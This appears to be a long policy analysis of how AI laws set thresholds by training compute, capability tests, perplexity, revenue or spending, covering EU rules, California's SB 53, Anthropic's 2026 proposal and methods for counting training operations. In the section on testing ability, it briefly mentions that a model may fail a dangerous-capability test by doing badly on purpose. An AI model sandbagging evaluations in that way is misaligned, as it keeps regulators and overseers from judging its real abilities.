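Hooker (2024), the best-known critic, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods and new designs let small models do what only large ones could before. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years.

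These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because they use parameter counts. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the formula 6 × *N* × *D*, Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon 180B's compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. This fivefold difference in compute still supports Hooker, but less strongly than the difference in parameters suggests.

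Hooker's point about forecasting is harder to answer. To set a sensible threshold, a regulator has to predict the amount of compute at which dangerous abilities appear. Scaling laws predict loss, but specific abilities often don't improve in step with it. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Regulators also need forecasts far beyond the existing data, where small errors build up.

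Two models trained with the same compute can also differ in danger because only one had safety training, or because only one has access to search tools and specialist documents. President Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for biological models. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without appearing decidedly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

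Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay misjudges what compute thresholds are for. They argue that if a large model turns out to be harmless, testing will show it and the developer can drop the precautions. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to react. Their reply addresses false alarms fairly well, but it does much less to address dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the testing stage. The two sides disagree mainly about how many such models there are, and nobody has counted them.

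### What has happened since 2024

Both papers cite the same estimate that techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or having a model reason step by step, can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. Hooker takes this as evidence that total training compute misses much of what matters. Heim and Koessler expected the techniques to improve most models and leave their ranking largely unchanged.

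According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than either.

To test more broadly whether compute tracks ability, researchers need a scale of ability that doesn't already assume a link with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to build one by combining many tests, even when models took different tests. On Epoch AI's combined index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. A forecast based on the slower rate would have been 16 points too low after two years. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models and a growing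 focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

Reinforcement learning uses training compute, so a law that counts it, as SB 53 does, can capture part of this change. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the initial run because later training typically added about 1%, but that advice now looks dated.

Compute used when people run a model is harder to handle, because no training total includes it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much. But if a threshold counted this compute, a model's total would depend on what each user did with it, and the developer couldn't know that total in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of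 AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs) and fine-tuning as further ways to gain ability with little compute.

Hooker was right that the relationship between compute and risk would change quickly. Heim and Koessler's narrower claim, that compute can serve as an initial filter, has held up better. The leading models still come from companies that use enormous amounts of compute, so a filter will catch most of them. Compute is much less useful for ranking two models of similar size, or for predicting how dangerous a model trained with 10^26 operations will be in three years.

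### Testing ability and estimating risk

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests, such as breaking into a protected network. This is closer to what a regulator cares about, but the threshold is hard to apply before a model is built, because there is nothing to test yet and forecasts of ability are unreliable.

Tests are also better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers asked badly or because it did badly on purpose, or its developer may choose easy tests. In *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, mtslive quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who asks what budget safety tests should allow if ability depends on how much computation a model uses to answer. A model that fails a hacking test on a budget of $100 might pass with $10,000, and a criminal group could afford the difference. A developer that wants to look harmless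 has a reason to prefer the smaller budget, so the regulator should set the budget.

Effective compute is meant to combine ability with compute. It is the amount of compute a model would have needed, with older algorithms, to perform as well as it does. But there is no agreement on which performance to match. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute internally but advise regulators against using it for now.

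A risk threshold directly limits the probability and size of the harm, like the $20 million limit on remaining expected harm in the running example. There is little history to estimate from, so such figures come mostly from modeling and expert judgment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* uses compute thresholds to pick out AI models for attention, and capability and risk thresholds to help decide what happens to them.

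### Money and users

Training cost is close to compute measured in dollars, but the amount of compute a dollar buys has been rising. Machine learning chips have been doubling the computation they provide per dollar about every two years. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the $100 million threshold in California's failed SB 1047 would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and twice as many two years later. A fixed cost threshold therefore lets larger models through every year unless someone lowers it. How to calculate the cost is also open to dispute, since a company that owns its chips can spread their cost over many projects.

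A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating companies instead of models, with duties that might begin at a certain annual spending on AI research or compute. A spending threshold would be harder to avoid than a threshold on training compute, because a developer would have to shrink its whole research program rather than trim one training run. Duties on the company can also cover models that it never releases. But spending is weak evidence of what a company is building. A retailer could spend a billion dollars a year on AI for its warehouses, while a small firm could distill a dangerous model for a few million. LawAI, a legal institute, prefers compute combined with other measures to thresholds based on the developer in its comments on California's frontier AI policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

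Revenue is easier to check than research spending and shows roughly who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a model using 10^27 FLOP and stay below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. It might also have little to lose after a disaster.

The number of users tracks how much damage an ordinary fault could do, but it doesn't measure the risk from a model that thieves steal before release or that a company uses only internally. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's recent figures show an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. A law based on the number of customers would count zero for that model.

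### Perplexity

Those figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a proposal that OpenAI published in November 2026. In it, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that developers compare models by how well they predict text. He also wants them to agree on limits that none will cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI systems.

The measurement applies to a base model, meaning one that has finished its initial training but not yet learned to reason at length or act as an assistant. Researchers give it text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Calling these probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ,

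$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i$$

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, and lower values are better. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among four tokens.

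The table shows scores on OpenAI's main test text, which is the company's internal code. The perplexities and average probabilities assume natural logarithms, as is usual, and each average is a geometric mean.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
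| OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

These differences are small for such large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Hooker's objection about forecasting therefore also applies to perplexity.

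One advantage of perplexity over compute is that better algorithms lower it. An employee of the auditor METR who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, considers it much better than compute alone for that reason. It is also easy to measure throughout training, so a developer could stop a run when perplexity reached an agreed limit.

Perplexity doesn't capture anything that happens after the initial training run. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and reasoning. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

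Comparing companies' models is also difficult because each company splits text into tokens differently. For example, one model might split a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 200, while another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.95, for a total of 190. The second model predicted the passage better, but its loss per token is higher. Microsoft's score is comparable only because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and tokenization method. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that laboratories may need to report bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text and would rank these two models correctly.

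Pachocki also admits that text is partly unpredictable and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of the avoidable error if that score is 0.60, but less than a quarter if it is 0.40.

Developers now want low scores, but a legal limit would also give those trying to avoid it a reason to want high ones. A developer could leave most code out of the initial training, do badly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. To catch this, a regulator would need varied test texts and probably a second measurement after all training had finished. There is nothing to enforce yet because Pachocki has set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

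### Combining measures

When a law uses two measures, its coverage depends heavily on whether a model must exceed both thresholds or just one. Suppose each measure misses 10% of dangerous models, and the misses are independent. A law that requires a model to exceed both thresholds misses 19% of dangerous models, while one that requires either misses only 1% but also covers many more harmless models.

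Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes in its analysis of the law. Requiring both keeps small companies out but also misses more models that the law should cover. The EU covers models above its compute threshold and lets the Commission designate others below it. Some versions of SB 1047 would also have covered models that performed about as well as those above the threshold, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the possibility of a second, lower compute threshold for some systems.

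Hooker would go further and replace the fixed threshold with an index of several measures, applied to the top 5% or 10% of models each year. Regulators would always have some models to examine, however the technology changed. But a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would make the list, since that would depend on what everyone else released. The list would also be easy to distort with trivial registrations. If developers registered 200 models, the top 5% would be ten models, and another 100 trivial registrations would add five more.

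A simpler combination uses compute to decide who is covered and stronger evidence to decide what the government may do. A blueprint from the advocacy group ARI keeps the 10^26 threshold for coverage but requires the government to go through the courts to halt a system, the most drastic step. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state still has to make.

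### One release and one designation

The EU's rules for rebuttal and designation can correct the compute threshold in both directions.

A developer might use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general assistant that works in 100 languages. Each extra language takes compute without making the model much better at anything dangerous. The developer would notify the Commission and submit test results showing that the model gives almost no help with hacking or weapons. If the Commission accepted that the model poses no systemic risk, the extra duties would no longer apply, but the developer would still have the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

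In the running example, an estimate based on compute alone would put expected harm at $300 million before any safety spending, and the efficient level of spending at $54 million. If the tests are right and expected harm is actually $10 million, the first dollar of safety spending prevents only 50 cents of harm, so the efficient level is zero. Requiring the $54 million anyway would prevent about $9 million of harm, so exempting the model leaves society about $45 million better off, before subtracting the cost of the tests.

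The tests could be wrong, though. If the model was as dangerous as its compute suggested and the developer also believed the tests, the developer would spend nothing on safety, and society would lose about $226 million compared with keeping the requirement. Lifting the requirement is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a mistaken clearance is below about one in six. Tests may be able to achieve this. For example, if 20 of every 100 models that reach this stage are dangerous and the tests catch 80% of those, 84 would be cleared, four of them (about 5%) by mistake.

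The second model uses only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, because its developer distilled it from a much larger one. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes this strategy and warns that it may not work in the EU, where officials can also rely on benchmarks and other technical evidence. Suppose the Commission designates the model because outside testers find it about as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP and because it has 12,000 registered business users in the EU, above the 10,000 at which the Act presumes a large effect on the market.

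If we estimate from compute, this model has an expected harm of $60 million and needs $22 million of safety spending. If we estimate from ability, the figures are $1 billion and $78 million. The developer would spend $32 million on its own, so a designation that raised its spending to $78 million before release would gain society the full $134 million.

But the evidence in this case appears only after release. If people use the model for two years and it is designated at the end of the first, the extra $46 million can reduce only the second year's expected harm, from $100 million to $10 million, so the net gain drops to $44 million. The Act's duty to notify the Commission arguably already covers a small model with abilities like these, but a developer that never runs the tests has nothing to report.

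## Choosing the number

The EU and the American states both measure training compute, but their main thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that neither number has a strong technical basis. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold before any model on the market had crossed it. A regulator starting from scratch could instead compare the consequences of two errors, covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones.

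### The price of each error

If the threshold is too low, developers of harmless models pay for tests and reports that prevent no harm. Depending on what the law requires, this could cost a few thousand dollars for a form or hundreds of millions for a long delay. If the threshold is too high, developers of some dangerous models stop spending on safety at the private stopping point, which costs society $134 million per model in the running example.

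Suppose that compliance costs $5 million a model and leads the developer of a dangerous model to spend the efficient amount on safety. (The $134 million already allows for the extra safety spending, so the $5 million is only for tests, audits and paperwork.) Let *q* be the share of newly covered models that are as dangerous as the 10^26 model in the running example. In millions of dollars, lowering the threshold pays when

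$$134\,q > 5$$

or when *q* is more than about one in 27. If a lower threshold brought in 54 models, compliance would cost $270 million. Two dangerous models among them would almost repay that, and three would leave society $132 million better off.

The case for lowering the threshold depends only on the models that the law would newly cover. The law covers the very largest models at either threshold, so even if they are the most dangerous, they are not a reason to lower it.

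The next table repeats the calculation for other duties. The costs are illustrative.

| Duty | Cost per covered model | Gain per dangerous model | Share that must be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration that lets officials prevent a tenth of the loss | $50,000 | $13 million | 1 in 268 |
| Disclosure that raises the developer's share of the harm by 20% | $2 million | $30 million | 1 in 15 |
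| Testing and audits that close the gap | $5 million | $134 million | 1 in 27 |
| A month's wait that closes the gap | $100 million | $134 million | 3 in 4 |

Disclosure costs less than half as much as testing in this table, but it prevents so much less harm that it is worthwhile only if a higher share of models are dangerous. A duty's low cost therefore doesn't by itself justify a low threshold. A flat minimum of $78 million is even harder to justify for a group of both dangerous and harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model wastes all of it. At least 37% of the newly covered models would have to be dangerous for the minimum to be worthwhile.

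If compute predicted danger perfectly, the regulator could ignore the shares and set the threshold where the cost of the gap equals the cost of compliance. In the running example, with expected harm proportional to compute, the threshold would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a $5 million duty and 1.6 × 10^25 for a $100 million one. A twentyfold increase in cost raises the threshold only about fourfold, but if every model were a tenth as dangerous as assumed, both thresholds would rise tenfold. So a regulator should probably focus more on estimating how much harm a model of a given size could do than on the exact cost of compliance.

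### When the duty is only to register

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell defend low thresholds for light duties in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Uncertainty about a risk can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. If a registration threshold turns out to be too low, some companies file unnecessary forms.

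In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had likely been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Registering all of them at $50,000 each would cost about $16 million, an eighth of the loss from a single dangerous model.

Casper and colleagues also expect documentation to change behavior, because courts can obtain it after an accident. Companies with no legal duty to document dangers have a reason not to, and lawyers sometimes advise them against it. A duty to keep records could therefore increase the share of the harm that the developer bears, though only for harms that reach a court.

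The argument is weaker for some of the other duties they classify as process, such as independent risk assessments, which may cost millions of dollars. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to such practices. But a lower threshold mostly brings in other developers, which may have made no such commitment. For those developers, the cost of the duty matters more than whether it counts as process.

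### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI's public list has 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. Only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so both counts are minimums for December 2026. The count above 10^26 has probably grown most, since the leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

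Even for mid-2025, the list is approximate. Epoch AI could not estimate the compute for eight of the 33 models and included them because of their performance and their developers' hardware. It thought another 22 models were below 10^25 but could not rule them out. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so perhaps only one model on the list was above the American threshold.

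A regulator could test the 31 models between the two thresholds to estimate how many are dangerous. But even if all 31 were harmless, the next group might not be. If one in 27 such models were dangerous in the long run, a group of 31 would contain no dangerous model about 31% of the time. The regulator would need to find about 80 harmless models in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

### Thirty by 2027 and two hundred by 2030

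The Center for Data Innovation warns that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred. Its figures come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Epoch AI first projected the size of each year's largest training run from trends in hardware spending, computation per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it had been since 2010, adjusting for how many developers stay near the frontier. Finally, it projected the total number of notable models and drew that many at random from this distribution.

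In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a run that matches today's largest will have a tenth of the compute of the largest run 18 months from now. A fixed threshold therefore covers many more models over time, even if the number of developers near the frontier grows slowly.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Above 10^26 by 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
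|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 |

The count can't confirm any of these forecasts because it ends in mid-2025, with two models. The median forecast requires about 28 more in the following year and a half, which a dozen companies could reach with two or three each. The conservative forecast of ten looks low now that leading models are trained with around 10^27 operations.

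*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Its median forecast for models above 10^26 by then is 81, while interpolating smoothly between Epoch AI's median figures gives roughly 120. The two forecasts are close enough to suggest the same problem, but they aren't independent because both use Epoch AI's data.

A law could cover more models than either forecast suggests. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and at thresholds far below the largest training runs, the total could be four times as high. It also counts a model and its later variants as one. For example, it groups DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 because the company built R1 from V3, but a law might count them separately.

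None of this makes a threshold of 10^26 too low by 2030. If the duty costs $5 million per model, covering 235 models would cost about $1.2 billion and would pay for itself if nine of them were as dangerous as the one in the running example. A long list is a bigger problem for the regulator's staff, who may have time to read ten safety reports carefully but not 200.

### A definition that moves

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. It points to the EU's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission amend the compute threshold. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

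A law that covers models with dangerous capabilities could apply to a very different set of models than a law that covers only the most advanced ones. If the law covers only the most advanced models, the list of covered models stays short, but a model drops off it when rivals overtake it. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, even if it is no longer on the list. If the law covers every model with that ability, the list gets longer as the ability spreads.

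In the running example, the second approach is better because the cost of the gap doesn't depend on how many stronger models exist. There is still a reasonable case for dropping older models. If anyone can already download ten models with a dangerous ability, careful safeguards on an eleventh prevent little harm. Society may also have better defenses by then. A regulator could look for evidence of either before dropping a model, instead of assuming that a model is safe because stronger ones exist.

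### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed federal rules in June 2026 that would start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the rules to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Under the full framework, a developer would have to meet both the compute and size tests to be covered (Anthropic, 2026). The framework also allows for a capability threshold later, since dangerous models may come to need less compute.

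The proposal combines a lower threshold with heavier duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that it was time to go beyond transparency and require technical testing of frontier models, as aviation regulators do for airplanes. Developers would have to pay for independent evaluation and strong security, and the government could block a dangerous release. Because heavier duties cost more, a larger share of the models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would have to be dangerous to justify the lower threshold.

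By mid-October, Anthropic had shared a draft bill with members of Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On November 30, EconoTimes reported, he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models and that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily.

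Sacks's figure is about right, but it shows only that the 10^25 threshold is old. At 4.6-fold growth a year, a hundredfold gap takes three years to open, which dates the threshold to roughly the time of GPT-4. A model can be far from the frontier and still be dangerous. Neither Sacks's objection nor Anthropic's summary of its framework includes an estimate of how many models between the threshold and the frontier are dangerous.

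The size test addresses most of his complaint about small firms. Under the June framework, a startup with $50 million of revenue and $200 million of research spending would have no duties, no matter what models it trained. His complaint would be stronger without a size test, since Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 includes some from startups such as Inflection and Mistral.

It does less to answer his complaint that the rules reach beyond the frontier. At 2024 prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, which almost any company with $500 million of AI revenue could afford. The rules would therefore cover a large software company that trained a modest model for its own products. Because the cutoffs are fixed in dollars, more companies will pass them as the industry grows, so the word "eventually" is partly justified, although those companies wouldn't be small.

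It is less clear whether the draft bill has the same protection. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the June proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the size limit to the framework and doesn't say whether the bill keeps it. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered four criticisms of the draft, none of which was the burden on smaller companies.

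*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes at length from Amodei's second essay on "pacing the frontier", also from November 30, but none of the quoted passages gives a compute threshold. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarizes Amodei's five principles from the essay, which include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

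If that wait cost as much as a delayed release, at $100 million a month, the bill would be $200 million to $300 million per model. That exceeds the $134 million gap, so the wait would not be worth the cost even if every covered model were as dangerous as the one in the running example. If the possible disaster were ten times larger, the gap would cost $1.9 billion, and the wait would be worth the cost if at least about one in ten models carried that risk at the lower estimate, or one in six at the higher. The company could still sell the model while it waited, so the true cost might be much lower. Even so, it would be odd to apply this duty from 10^25 merely because testing starts there.

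For developers of harmless models, the main costs of a low threshold would be testing, evaluation and security. The power to block a model would add less, because judges would rarely use it against these developers. Under the draft bill, a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The two men also disagree about whether new rules are needed. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued that product liability and customers already punish unsafe behavior, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need outside evaluators to police competitors behind the frontier. Amodei supports keeping liability but argues in his essay that it isn't enough alone. Liability is weak when the possible harm exceeds a company's assets, which is more likely for a small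 competitor than for OpenAI. Anthropic would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same costs, as Sacks suspects, but this doesn't show that the threshold is wrong.

### What a revenue test adds

A revenue test keeps the cost of compliance small relative to the company. If compliance costs $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 25% for one with $20 million. An earlier Anthropic proposal, limited to transparency, mentioned revenue of about $100 million as a possible cutoff. At that level, the same cost would be 5% of revenue.

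A test based on company size can also make the law more durable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that an AI system's abilities now depend partly on the software around its models and the computing power used to run them, neither of which is included in a training compute total. US law often regulates financial companies and insurers as whole businesses because their risky products change quickly. A size test on its own would treat AI developers the same way. If a law covers only companies that meet both a size test and a compute threshold, as Anthropic's framework does, a large company can still avoid it by staying below the compute threshold.

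Illinois's SB 315 shows that a law is easier to pass when it spares small companies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* says the law applies only to the very largest developers, and takes endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. The endorsements are useful evidence of the cost to those two companies, but not to a startup.

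However, a revenue test leaves out the developers with the least to lose. In the running example, a developer with $2 billion at stake in a $100 billion disaster spends nothing on safety. Its gap costs society $902 million, almost seven times as much as the gap for a developer with $10 billion at stake. At a cost of $5 million per model, a duty that covers such developers is worthwhile even if only one in 180 of their models is as dangerous as the one in the example.

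Perhaps few small firms can train such a model, but some can. At 2024 prices, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a company with a $300 million research budget could afford it and stay below both of Anthropic's cutoffs. The research-spending cutoff does cover a richer startup that spends over $1 billion a year on research before it has any sales.

A government could protect small firms in other ways, such as by giving them lighter duties, as California does, or by paying for their compliance. Compliance for 20 small developers with one model each would cost $100 million, about a ninth of the loss from a single dangerous model.

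## Counting a model's training operations

The simple estimate of six operations per parameter per token covers only a model's initial training, or pre-training. Developers now train models in several further stages, and the laws differ on which of these count toward the total. For a model close to a threshold, whether the duties apply can depend on which stages are counted.

### What goes into the total

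The most detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also set the 10^23 threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 threshold, they count only operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters.

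The American laws each specify in one sentence which training counts. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words, as does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, which predates the signed act. All three count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

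The table shows these rules applied to a hypothetical model with 120 billion parameters, all active on every token. Operations are in units of 10^24.

| Work | Amount | Operations | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 13 trillion tokens | 9.36 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: writing attempts | 2 trillion tokens | 0.48 | Probably counts | Probably counts |
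| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.36 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 10 billion tokens | 0.01 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing training data with a model | 1 trillion tokens, a tenth of them kept | 0.24 | Counts, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Discarded experiments | Several small runs | 2.00 | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training other models merged into this one | None here | 0 | Counts | Not mentioned |

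This model's pre-training took 9.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. Adding the other operations that count or probably count toward the threshold brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the increase. The model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer then updates its parameters using some of them. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, and updating takes six. The state laws mention reinforcement learning, so they presumably cover both steps. The EU annex doesn't mention it, but the updates clearly count there, and the attempts probably do too, since they closely resemble training data that a model generates for itself. Without the attempts, the total would be 9.97 × 10^24, just below the threshold for the EU's heavier duties.

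The annex excludes the training of reward models, which score the attempts. A strict reading of the state laws might include that training, because they count computing "for" reinforcement learning without limiting it to particular models.

When a developer uses a model to write training data, the EU counts the operations used to generate all of it, including data the developer discards. If the model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. But if the whole experiment fails and the developer keeps nothing, none of them count. Operations used to generate data that anyone can download don't count either, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

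In the EU, discarded training runs don't count toward the threshold if the developer gained only knowledge from them. Safety tests that leave the model unchanged don't count either. This matters for safety spending because a developer near the threshold could otherwise stay below it by testing less. The state laws don't mention tests, but running one is hardly training or modifying a model. None of the rules explains how to count work that a developer repeats after a crash.

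Merging means combining the parameters of two or more trained models, for example by averaging them. It takes very little computation, but the EU count includes the training of every model merged. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model with a count of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If both began as copies of the same model, a sensible count would include their shared training only once, though the annex doesn't state this.

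### Counting from the design and from the chips

The Commission lets developers count in any way that they believe is accurate to within 30%. It describes two methods. One multiplies parameters by tokens, as above. The other starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the chips' average speed as a share of their theoretical top speed. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

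Suppose the developer of the invented model ran pre-training on 8,000 chips for 40 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100.

| Method | Pre-training total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Design: 6 × 120 billion × 13 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Chips, at 30% utilization | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Chips, at 35% | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Chips, at 40% | 1.09 × 10^25 |
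| Chips, at 50% | 1.37 × 10^25 |

The two methods agree if utilization was about 34%. At 50%, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the hardware method gives a total 46% higher than the design method does, enough to cross the threshold. A developer that has measured utilization won't be this far off, but one planning a run has to guess what it will be.

In one of the Commission's examples, the guessed utilization was probably much too high. The Commission estimates that training a language model with one billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 chip-hours at 50% utilization. By the design formula, that total would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex.

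To save memory, many developers delete intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. The Commission excludes this recalculation, so a raw count from the chips could be a third too high. The design formula also gives ten times the right answer if it counts all the parameters of a model that uses only a tenth of them for each token.

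With a 30% margin, a model estimated at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the EU threshold. A developer that used 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.6 × 10^24 and still be within the margin. In the model of bunching, a $10 million duty leads developers whose ideal size is up to 1.26 times the threshold to train smaller models. A favorable estimate would let nearly all of them avoid the duty without giving up any compute. The guidelines require developers to use their best judgment and record their assumptions. Deliberately choosing the lowest figure would break the guidelines, but the violation would be hard to prove. The state laws don't specify a method or a margin.

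### When one firm modifies another's model

Many firms start from a model someone else trained. Under the EU guidelines, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

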